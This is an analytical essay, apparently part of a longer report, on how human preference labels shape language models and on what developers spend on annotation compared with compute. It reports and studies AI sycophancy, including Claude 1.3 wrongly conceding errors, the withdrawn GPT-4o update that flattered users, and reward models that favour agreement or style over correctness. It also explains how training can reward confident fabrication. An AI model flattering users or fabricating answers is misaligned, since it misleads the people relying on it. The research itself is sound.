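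Two studies found that reversing some existing labels improved the trained models. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), the 20% of pairs with the weakest measured preference harmed the reward model, and reversing their labels improved it. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the labels that a model judged wrong, which were 25% of the labels in Anthropic's data and 20% in a set of summaries. Language models trained on the altered labels beat the model they started from more often than models trained on the original labels did. Reversing random labels would not make them useful, so most of the labels in these groups must have been wrong, at least by the standard of the tests.

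Training methods that assume uniform noise have a problem when labeling errors are more common on some items than others. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), for instance, tests its methods by flipping 20% and 40% of labels. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the probability of a flip depend on the item, which seems closer to how people make mistakes.

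### Small curated sets and large raw ones

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest experiment on cleaning up preference data. The AI company Skywork gathered 40 million public comparisons, many of which language models had labeled. Fewer than 20 annotators checked a small part of them over about nine months. The annotators could search the web, run code and consult chatbots, but had to make the final decision themselves. Language models then labeled similar pairs, using the human decisions as examples. Finally, reward models trained on this material sorted the rest without further human help, which left 26 million pairs.

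Liu and colleagues compared several versions of the data after eight rounds of the part that involved people. The scores are averages over tests in which a reward model has to pick the better answer:

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original labels | 72.2 |
| Pairs that passed a check by models alone | 74.2 |
| Pairs that passed the check guided by people | 79.0 |
| The same, plus rejected pairs with their labels reversed | 83.0 |

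Adding 12 million unchecked pairs brought almost no improvement, but about 290,000 checked pairs were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier public reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

This seems to conflict with the flipping experiments, in which reward models tolerated a lot of noise. Random errors in the 12 million pairs should have averaged out, so either the errors followed patterns or the model learned nothing new from the pairs. The last row of the table supports the first explanation, because the rejected pairs became useful once their labels were reversed. People who checked a sample of the reversals made in the later, automatic stage agreed with 92% of them.

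The experiment doesn't show that every human label is better than a machine's, because in a smaller comparison most of the benefit came from giving annotators the means to check the answers. Reward models in that comparison started from a score of 71.0. Human checks raised it to 71.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, to 72.1 when they also had criteria written for the item, and to 74.2 when they could also use search and other tools. The groups of pairs used for this comparison already differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain to 71.4 may not be real.

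Quantity also matters, since scores kept rising as Liu and colleagues added checked pairs. But simply merging popular public datasets did not help. A reward model trained on all of them scored 68.9, while one trained on the best single dataset scored 69.4.

Language models trained with the new reward model also scored higher. On four chat tests, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 33.2 before reinforcement learning, 34.4 after training with the better of two earlier Skywork reward models, and 40.9 with the new one. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 40.0, 49.0 and 52.3. AI judges score these tests, so part of the gain could come from preferences they share with the reward model.

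### Preference for length

A habit of favoring long answers passes through two stages before it affects a chatbot. The reward model first learns it from the comparisons, and optimization then strengthens it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the mathematics of the second stage. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(k × reward), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The number k measures how hard the developer optimizes. For two kinds of answer that differ only by a bonus b,

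odds after training = odds before training × e^(k × b)

Suppose a model initially writes long and short answers equally often, and the reward model has learned the bonus of 1.2 for length. This bonus corresponds to annotators choosing the longer of two equally good answers 77% of the time. With k = 1, the trained model also writes long answers 77% of the time. With k = 3, it does so 97% of the time, a stronger preference for length than the annotators had.

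Reward models do learn such habits. RM-Bench, one of the tests that Liu and colleagues used, pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one and varies their style. An earlier Skywork reward model with 27 billion parameters picked the correct answer 89% of the time when the style favored it, but only 42% of the time, worse than guessing, when the incorrect answer was more elaborate in style. The preference for style reversed its judgments, as the length bonus does in the vaccine example. The best model trained on the 26 million checked pairs scored 97.0% and 86.5% in the same two conditions, so better labels removed most of this weakness, though they also improved the model overall.

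Annotators may not be the only source of the bias toward length. In Wu's reward models, the correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them flipped, although Wu compares two different kinds of correlation, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Flipping half the labels removes any overall preference from them, so the bias probably came from the model or the training procedure. Label noise can therefore allow a bias that the annotators didn't have. It is also unclear how much of a preference for length is a distortion, since many long answers are more complete and some annotators like detail, as the comparisons that Zhang and colleagues examined suggest.

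### Preference for agreement

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users when it should correct them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in five assistants of the time. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

To see whether human judgments encouraged sycophancy, the researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data by 23 features, such as being more truthful or less assertive. They then estimated how each feature affected annotators' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but no single feature changed an answer's probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Annotators also favored truthful answers. When the researchers optimized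 answers against the reward model behind Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

A Meta study, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, makes the human contribution look even weaker. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with a user is often right. They had a language model grade how agreeable the answers in three datasets were and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The model's judgments of inappropriate agreement matched people's about 92% of the time.

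| Dataset | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Much of the preference for agreeable answers came from cases where the user was right. When the user made an unjustified moral claim, the more agreeable answer's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in Anthropic's data, while in Community Alignment it lost slightly more often than it won. Unlike Chatbot Arena, Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. The datasets also contain different questions and answers, so the comparison can't show which difference caused the results to vary.

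Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these data weaken the idea that annotators simply teach models to flatter. But training can strengthen a weak preference in the data. In Anthropic's data, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time, excluding ties. If a reward model turned this into a bonus for agreement, the formula above would raise the share of agreeable answers from 50% to 59% with k = 1, and to about 86% with k = 5. A good reward model might instead reward agreement more when the user is right. The researchers did not train models on the three datasets, so their study does not show what a reward model would learn from them.

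Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models favor sycophantic answers. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions and had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. For 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers got the higher average reward. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on these prompts and less common on the majority, where the reward favored correction. The experiment traces sycophancy to the reward models but not to annotators, because other factors may have shaped the scores.

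*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) attributes the bias toward agreeable answers to the response format. It argues that a choice between two answers can't separate "better" from "more agreeable", so no amount of comparison data will remove the bias. But Community Alignment's annotators also chose among answers, and they hardly favored agreement. The format may allow the bias, but something about the people, the questions or the instructions must cause it.

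### When users do the rating

Users who rate a chatbot have more reason than annotators to reward agreement, because they are judging replies about their own lives, while annotators usually judge replies written to someone else.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini that newer models have replaced. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They sided with the writer 51% of the time on 2,000 posts in which a Reddit community had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

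The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. Those who talked to the endorsing chatbot felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends. Across the experiments, people rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality.

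Cheng and colleagues warn that training on such ratings would encourage sycophancy, though they did not train a model themselves. Their study also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so participants may have been marking down disapproval as much as rewarding praise. In either case, a reward model trained on the participants' ratings would score the endorsing replies higher.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first statement,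 *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had said it focused too much on short-term feedback.

The safeguards failed partly because they relied on similar evidence. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide whether to launch it measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update.

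This is the clearest known case of human ratings contributing to sycophancy in a widely used product, but it can't show how much they contributed, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment. The ratings weren't necessarily label errors, since a thumbs-up may have accurately recorded that a user liked a reply. But training treated replies that pleased users at the time as if they also served them well.

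### Is annotation the most upstream cause?

Phan calls annotation "the most upstream intervention point" for sycophancy, confident fabrication and poor calibration (expressing more or less certainty than the evidence supports). Phan accepts that other causes may operate as well, and says that better annotation would be necessary but perhaps not sufficient. The rival explanations make different predictions:

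| Possible cause | What it predicts | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators' judgments | Correcting the labels reduces the failure | Train the same model on the same answers with original and corrected labels |
| The training objective | The failure persists even with perfect labels | Keep the labels and change how the reward treats errors and uncertainty |
| Optimization against an imperfect reward | The failure grows as training continues and the reward rises | Have people check the answers at several stages of training |
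| Pretraining data | The failure is present before post-training | Test the model before post-training, and give different starting models the same post-training |

Training can encourage a model to fabricate answers even when every grade is accurate. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing a little-known chemist's birthday. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, guessing averages 0.2 points and "I don't know" earns nothing, so training encourages the guess. Changing the scoring rule removes this incentive. If wrong answers lose 1 point and "I don't know" still earns 0, guessing averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, so admitting ignorance scores better.

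Pretraining also contributes to models' false statements. A model that has learned to continue text will produce a plausible date whether or not it has learned the right one. Annotators didn't create this problem, but they can make it worse by approving false statements that sound confident, as the crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment did.

Optimization can harm calibration in a similar way. Suppose 60% of experts prefer one treatment, and a reward model learns this split perfectly. The trained model recommends that treatment 60% of the time with k = 1 and 88% of the time with k = 5. Keeping every expert's vote instead of a majority label would not prevent this.

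The evidence that annotation affects a model's behavior is strongest for sycophancy, where the data, the reward models and the GPT-4o update all support it. The starting model also matters, because Shapira and colleagues show that optimization has little to amplify if a model almost always corrects a given mistake before this training. Some of the pressure toward sycophancy also comes from sources other than human annotation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small language model with an AI judge whose rubrics emphasized values such as empathy and social harmony. It agreed inappropriately 3 percentage points more often than models trained with rubrics that played down the same values. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and when values were chosen at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

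They also gave 14 finished models a profile of the user just before the question, which raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points. The models' training hadn't changed, so a developer could reduce this part of the problem by changing what the model sees during use. Comparing these two figures with the 10.6-point difference in Anthropic's data can't rank the causes, because the 10.6-point figure describes people's choices rather than models' behavior.

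The first experiment in the table would be the decisive one. Liu and colleagues came close to running it for reward models in general, and found that correcting labels can matter a great deal. None of these studies ran a comparable experiment on sycophancy, fabrication or calibration in a finished chatbot. For now, there is good evidence that annotation contributes to sycophancy, and it plausibly contributes to fabrication and poor calibration. It is hard to call annotation the earliest cause of any of them, since developers choose the pretraining data, the target and often the objective before annotation begins.

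### When software gives the reward

One way to avoid annotators' biases is to reward a model only for passing automatic checks. Fatigue doesn't affect these checks, and they give no extra reward for longer or more flattering answers, but people still have to write the checks.

Suppose the task is to write a program that splits a restaurant bill. If three people split $100, equal shares of $33.33 add up to $99.99. An annotator might accept any sensible way of handling the missing cent. Whoever writes a test has to decide in advance who pays it, or allow several answers. If they require the first person to pay $33.34 but leave that out of the task description, a good program that charges the last person the extra cent will fail.

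| Judgment | With annotators | With automatic checks |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two outputs is better | Someone decides for every pair | Nobody has to decide |
| What counts as correct | Guidelines, which annotators interpret case by case | The test's author decides in advance |
| Which faults matter | Annotators weigh them in each output | Only faults that a test covers affect the reward |
| What an honest "I don't know" is worth | Depends on the annotator | Depends on the scoring rule |
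| Whether the result is clear or pleasant to use | Annotators may take it into account | Ignored, unless someone adds another grade |

This changes the kind of error to expect. Annotators who occasionally misjudge the missing cent produce mostly random errors, while a faulty test distorts the grades by penalizing the same good solution every time. Shapira and colleagues therefore treat a biased reward in such settings as a failure of specification, not as a reflection of what people prefer. The repair can take much less work, since correcting one test corrects every grade it gives from then on. But experts easily overlook such errors, as OpenAI's engineers did when they approved the faulty benchmark tasks.

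Automatic checks also cover only part of what people ask of chatbots. Liu and colleagues argue that simple rules often can't capture complex preferences, so they still build reward models. A program can check whether a bill adds up, but there is no reference answer when someone asks whether they were wrong to leave a friend's wedding early. To train on that question, a developer needs a reward model or a rubric, and someone has to decide how much sympathy the rubric should reward.

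## Spending and research compared with compute, architecture and talent

Deciding what a rubric should reward takes people's time, and so does every comparison, correction and demonstration. Phan argues that this work has received little investment. The broader claim is that developers neglect annotation compared with compute (computing power), architecture (the internal design of a model) and talent. It combines four premises:

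1. Developers spend little money on annotation.
2. The money they do spend buys more labels, not better pipelines.
3. Few researchers study how to design annotation.
4. More money or research would improve models a great deal.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. A company might spend billions on labels and still design its pipelines badly, or spend little because spending more would not help.

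### What developers pay for annotation

Mercor, a company founded in 2023, recruits lawyers, doctors, writers and other professionals to grade AI outputs and supply training data. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* put its gross revenue at $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of this, roughly $560 million, came from companies that build large AI models. Its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

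Sacra estimates that Mercor's annualized revenue was $34.6 million at the end of 2024, $760 million at the end of 2025 and $3 billion at the end of October 2026. Annualized revenue projects recent sales over a full year, so Mercor has not yet earned $3 billion in any one year. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026), who runs Mercor, announced that investors had valued it at $20 billion in a $750 million funding round. That valuation reflects what investors expect Mercor to earn and does not measure spending on annotation.

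Developers spend a lot on human data in absolute terms. At its October rate, Mercor alone would receive more than $2 billion a year from them, though it may have won some of its business from competitors. Scale AI, another supplier, had revenue of about $870 million in 2024 and expected $2 billion in 2025, according to a Bloomberg report quoted by Zhu and Kang in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*.

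### Compute and staff

Compute costs far more than human annotation. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At that rate, the $433 million it spent in all of 2023 would last about four days. 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026) puts the quarter's figure at $9.9 billion, or 58% of revenue. More than half of this spending was for short-term commitments, which cost considerably more than long-term contracts for similar compute. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

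At October's rate, Mercor's customers together pay it about $750 million a quarter. Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 was 13 times as large, but part of it was for running Claude for customers, not for research and development (R&D). In 2025, about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending went to R&D. Even if that share had fallen to 30%, R&D compute would have cost about $3 billion that quarter, four times what Mercor's customers would pay it.

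Anthropic also spent $1.7 billion on its employees that quarter, according to the company's updated filing for its stock market listing, as reported in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026). The average was $106,920 per employee per month, or about $1.28 million a year. This covers all staff, so it doesn't show what researchers earn. At the extreme, one researcher reportedly joined Meta for a package worth more than $1 billion and left after a year. The package's stated value exceeded Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026, though someone who leaves early may not collect all of it.

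Spending on annotation overlaps with spending on compute and staff. A lab that trains a trial model to test a batch of labels counts the cost as compute, and it counts the pay of researchers who write guidelines or study disagreement between annotators as staff costs. Suppliers' revenue therefore understates the full cost of annotation.

No public figure exists for spending on architecture research. This spending goes mostly to salaries and experiments, which companies report together with the salaries and experiments for everything else, including data. We can therefore compare spending on annotation with spending on compute and staff, at least roughly, but not with spending on architecture.

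### Did labels cost more than compute in 2024?

Zhu and Kang, by contrast, estimated that data labeling cost about 3.1 times as much as compute in 2024, and warned that human data would become the bottleneck for AI progress if the trend continued. They calculated this ratio by dividing the combined estimated revenue of companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox by the reported compute cost of training leading models from that year: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 2.

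As they acknowledge, the compute figure covers only the final training runs, which produced the versions that the companies released. Before a final run, a company pays for experiments at various scales, for synthetic data (training material written by models) and for models it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much of three companies' R&D compute spending went to final runs. If all developers had the same share as one of these companies, we could convert the ratio of 3.1 by multiplying it by that share:

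| Company | Final runs as a share of R&D compute spending | Labeling cost per $1 of R&D compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9.6% | $0.30 |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | $0.38 |
| MiniMax | 22.6% | $0.70 |

Labeling costs less than R&D compute in every row. The shares are rough, and MiniMax's would fall to about 12% without its Hailuo models, whose training costs are especially uncertain.

Even the converted ratios are probably too high, because the labeling firms' revenue came from all their customers, while the compute was only that of the listed models' developers. None of those models is Google's, for example, so any labels that Google bought would count but its compute would not. A carmaker that bought labeled photographs of streets would also raise the ratio. However, the firms' revenue leaves out annotators whom developers hired directly, which lowers the ratio.

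Spending on human data can look large or small depending on which compute figure it is compared with. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which roughly $500 million went to final training runs. If OpenAI had also spent a hypothetical $500 million on human data, the data would have cost about as much as the final training runs but only a tenth as much as all R&D compute.

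The $5 billion figure is also uncertain, because it comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors before the year ended, and Epoch AI had to guess how the company spread some research costs over several years. But only a large error would change the comparison, since Scale AI's revenue from all its customers that year was about 17% of this amount.

Company accounts provide another check. Epoch AI also broke down spending at three developers in 2025, in millions of dollars:

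| | Anthropic, full year | MiniMax, first nine months | Z.ai, first half |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for running models | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff and everything else | 2,900 | 134 | 120 |

There is no separate line for human data, but it should fall in the last row, which also covers engineers, offices and advertising. Even if these companies had spent that entire row on annotators, annotation would still have cost less than R&D compute. The figures for Anthropic come from press reports of its projections near the end of the year, and those for the two Chinese companies from the documents they published when they listed their shares.

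Zhu and Kang also calculated that labeling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while compute costs grew 1.3-fold. They say that Mercor largely drove the increase and that such growth won't continue. But Mercor was too small to have driven an 88-fold increase in the industry's total revenue. By Sacra's estimate, Mercor's annualized revenue at the end of 2024 was about 4% of what Scale AI earned that year. The 88-fold figure looks more like an average of individual companies' growth rates, in which a tiny company can count as much as a large one.

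They give two examples. MiniMax spent about $500,000 on compute to train its M1 model with reinforcement learning on about 140,000 items. If people had labeled each item for $100, the labels would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much. SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries, needed $360 of compute. At $100 each, its 600 annotations would have cost $60,000, or 167 times as much.

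Zhu and Kang assumed the price of $100 per item, and they note that another model could have supplied the M1 data. The AI developer in Beijing whose order passed through a chain of subcontractors reportedly paid 50 yuan, or about $7, per item. At that price, MiniMax's data would have cost just under $1 million, only about twice as much as the compute. The $500,000 of compute was also a small part of the company's computing costs. Even at $100 per item, the data would have cost about a tenth of what MiniMax spent on R&D compute in the first nine months of 2025.

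The examples are more informative about small projects. Once someone else has built a capable model and worked out how to train it further, the additional training can be very cheap, and a few hundred good training examples may become the main expense. Zhu and Kang sensibly recommend that organizations tracking AI spending also track human data, since Epoch AI's breakdown can only set an upper limit on what the three companies spent on it.

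### Labels or better pipelines

A large annotation budget could go almost entirely towards producing more labels in the same way. Mercor's finances give a rough idea of where the money goes. The company pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿* (茄子, 2026). Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs like these, was 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. This margin must cover recruiting, software, sales, research and any profit, so Mercor probably spends only a small part of what customers pay on better pipelines.

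However, the two thirds that goes to contractors buys more than labels. An expert who writes a rubric decides what counts as a good answer, which is part of designing the pipeline. Mercor also bought Deeptune, whose team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practice in. Foody writes that some of the new funding will go towards research and more such environments, but he gives no amounts.

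Much of the design work happens inside the AI labs, as it did for InstructGPT, so a lab that did more of it would report higher staff costs rather than a larger annotation budget.

Good design can also be cheap, so a small share of the budget may be enough for it. Repeating 5% of the items to check annotators' consistency, as in Ghafouri and colleagues' example, adds 5% to the cost of the labels. Trials with five people, like those Tamber and colleagues ran for their privacy interface, would cost a large project little. A team could do both, spend more than 90% of its money on ordinary labels and still have a carefully designed pipeline.

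Skipping inexpensive steps is more worrying. Most of the papers with human annotators that Klie and colleagues examined mentioned neither a pilot study nor gold questions. This supports the premise that annotation processes are poorly designed, at least for published text datasets. But the sample ends in 2022 and provides little evidence about what large labs do today.

Annotators can also receive less than a developer spends on their work. In the Beijing case, students reportedly received at most 6% of the price of each item, so more money alone would not have fixed the process.

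### How much research there is

Many people study annotation design. Researchers have run randomized experiments on screen layout, suggested answers and bonuses, and have compared sketches and edits with simple choices. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating how reliable each judge is. The Learning with Disagreements competition attracted 30 teams in 2023 and 15 in 2025. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and NVIDIA have published details of how they collected or checked human judgments.

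The amount of research on annotation is harder to measure. The papers that Munir and colleagues reviewed made up 1.1% of the conference papers they searched, and those mainly about RLHF or AI alignment made up about 0.1%. These shares probably understate it, because the search favored critical papers and may have missed technical studies of interfaces or reward models. A broader keyword count would overstate it, because the reviewers rejected most of the papers their first search returned.

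The 1.1% also can't show that annotation receives less attention than architecture, because there is no matching count of architecture papers from the same conferences. Published papers can't show how much research companies keep private, either. Lambert points out that commercial RLHF is closed, and a lab that found a better way to question its annotators might have good reason not to tell its competitors.

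Many published experiments measure the labels but not their effect on a trained model. Dsouza and Kovatchev tested ratings against comparisons, and Shi and colleagues evaluated a tool that splits answers into claims, but neither team trained a model on the resulting labels. A format that makes annotators agree more often may not improve the model, and may harm it if the agreement comes from a shared bias.

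Other teams did train models, but much smaller ones than the leading commercial models. Kern and colleagues used BERT to study screen layout, and Tamber and colleagues trained three small agents to test the value of written reasons. It is therefore unclear how much these design choices matter for models that start with far more knowledge and can do some of the checking themselves.

Nobody has tested Phan's full pipeline, in which experts give reasons and review one another's judgments. The most useful test would be to divide one budget between that pipeline and a larger number of ordinary judgments, train a copy of the same model on each set, and compare the two copies on new cases. It would also help settle whether developers are underinvesting, because it would measure what they could gain by spending the same money differently.

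### What more spending would buy

Developers neglect annotation if moving some money from compute to annotation would produce better models. The fact that they spend less on annotation than on compute doesn't show that it would.

The answer depends on what kind of data the money buys. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines whether a shortage of data could stop AI systems from rapidly speeding up AI research. It distinguishes three things a developer may lack:

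- Quantity means more of the same kind of data, such as further programming tasks at the same level of difficulty.
- Quality means data that shows the same skills at a higher level. Examples are an expert's step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems, or a collection from which someone has removed the worst items.
- Coverage means data about skills that are missing altogether. For example, a developer may have many finished financial spreadsheets but no record of how analysts built them.

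More data alone can be almost useless, as with the 12 million unchecked comparisons that Liu and colleagues tried at Skywork. But adding more checked comparisons kept helping, so quantity can still matter once quality is high.

Improving label quality can be cheap. Skywork needed fewer than 20 annotators over about nine months. If each had cost $100,000 a year, their work would have cost at most about $1.5 million, which Anthropic spends on compute roughly every 20 minutes. This estimate excludes Skywork's researchers and computers, but it suggests that the return on careful checking can be very high. The benefit wouldn't necessarily grow in proportion to spending, however. Skywork also started with a large collection of flawed public data, and a lab that already checks its labels carefully would have less to gain.

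Better data may also explain some of the progress that researchers credit to better model designs and training methods, such as when a new model matches an older one with less training compute. Forethought considers it plausible that a large part of such gains comes from data quality. If so, the returns to data work have been higher, and the returns to architecture lower, than they appear. But much of this data work consists of filtering text from the internet, which requires hardly any annotation.

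Very large sums could be useful for covering more occupations, since data about one job may help little with another. Foody writes that the United States has more than 800 occupations, each including tasks on which nobody has tested AI models. He has a financial interest in such spending, because Mercor sells access to people in those occupations.

Forethought imagines 1,000 people in each job recording their screens and wearing video cameras for four months, which would capture about 300 years of experience per job. Paying each participant $3,000 a month across 800 occupations would cost $9.6 billion, close to what Anthropic spent on compute in one quarter. In this scenario, future AI systems learn from examples as efficiently as people do. Current systems would need much more data. Employers might also refuse to take part, because the recordings could help competitors copy what makes their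 business valuable. Someone would still have to judge how well people did the work, because the recordings would only show what they did.

### How much progress depends on expert data

A cap of $100 million a year on what each AI developer pays people to write or label individual items would cut spending drastically. If five developers accounted equally for Mercor's revenue from model makers, each would be paying that one company more than $500 million a year at October's rate.

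A skeptic about expert data might still expect AI progress to slow by less than a quarter. Developers spend more on researchers and experiments, which can improve data without anyone labeling more items. For example, a researcher may find a better way to filter a billion documents while reading only a few of them. Models can also write training tasks and check answers, so the same amount of human work accomplishes more each year. Many annotation tasks also require sound judgment more than expertise that the model lacks.

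Some evidence supports this view. At Meta, a model learned from experts' rubrics and then wrote the rubrics for the final training. At Skywork, a small amount of human work guided the sorting of millions of comparisons. But Skywork's reward models did better when people had guided the checking than when models had done it alone, so people still contributed something that the models could not.

The main question is how well skills transfer between fields. If a model that learns to find its own mistakes in mathematics and programming also becomes better at finding them in contracts, developers need few lawyers. Otherwise, they need experts for every kind of work. Forethought considers transfer from reinforcement learning fairly limited so far. If this continues, developers may have to build data for most parts of AI research, for example by recording researchers' screens, before they can automate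 it. Good transfer would make the $100 million limit much less harmful.

The need for experts could also decline as models surpass them. Developers have so far improved their data partly by drawing on what skilled people already know. A model better than any human expert could not be improved this way, so AI systems would have to create better examples themselves, which Forethought expects to be harder but possible. Its argument concerns skill, and when the data is meant to capture what people want, as with tenants and landlords, those people remain the source of the information however capable the model becomes.

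### Why companies might spend too little

AI companies have a strong incentive to pay for better annotation if it is valuable, and their rapidly growing payments to Mercor suggest that they expect it to help. But companies can have reasons to spend less than would be best for everyone.

Copying discourages spending on expert data, because a company that pays experts to improve its model's answers can't stop others from learning from those answers. Denain and Wu note that, according to Anthropic, MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. But ideas about architecture also spread, through publications and rumors, so this doesn't show that copying discourages spending on annotation more than spending on architecture.

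Label quality is also hard for buyers to judge. A lab can easily count the labels it receives, but even high agreement among annotators doesn't show that the labels are accurate. This gives suppliers a reason to compete on volume and price. Compute is easier to judge, because a lab can measure a chip's speed before ordering thousands.

A company doesn't receive all the benefits of better labels. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people gave higher ratings to the flattering replies that made them less willing to repair a conflict. A company that paid annotators to identify and correct this kind of flattery might lose some users, while part of the benefit would go to the friends and relatives who received an apology.
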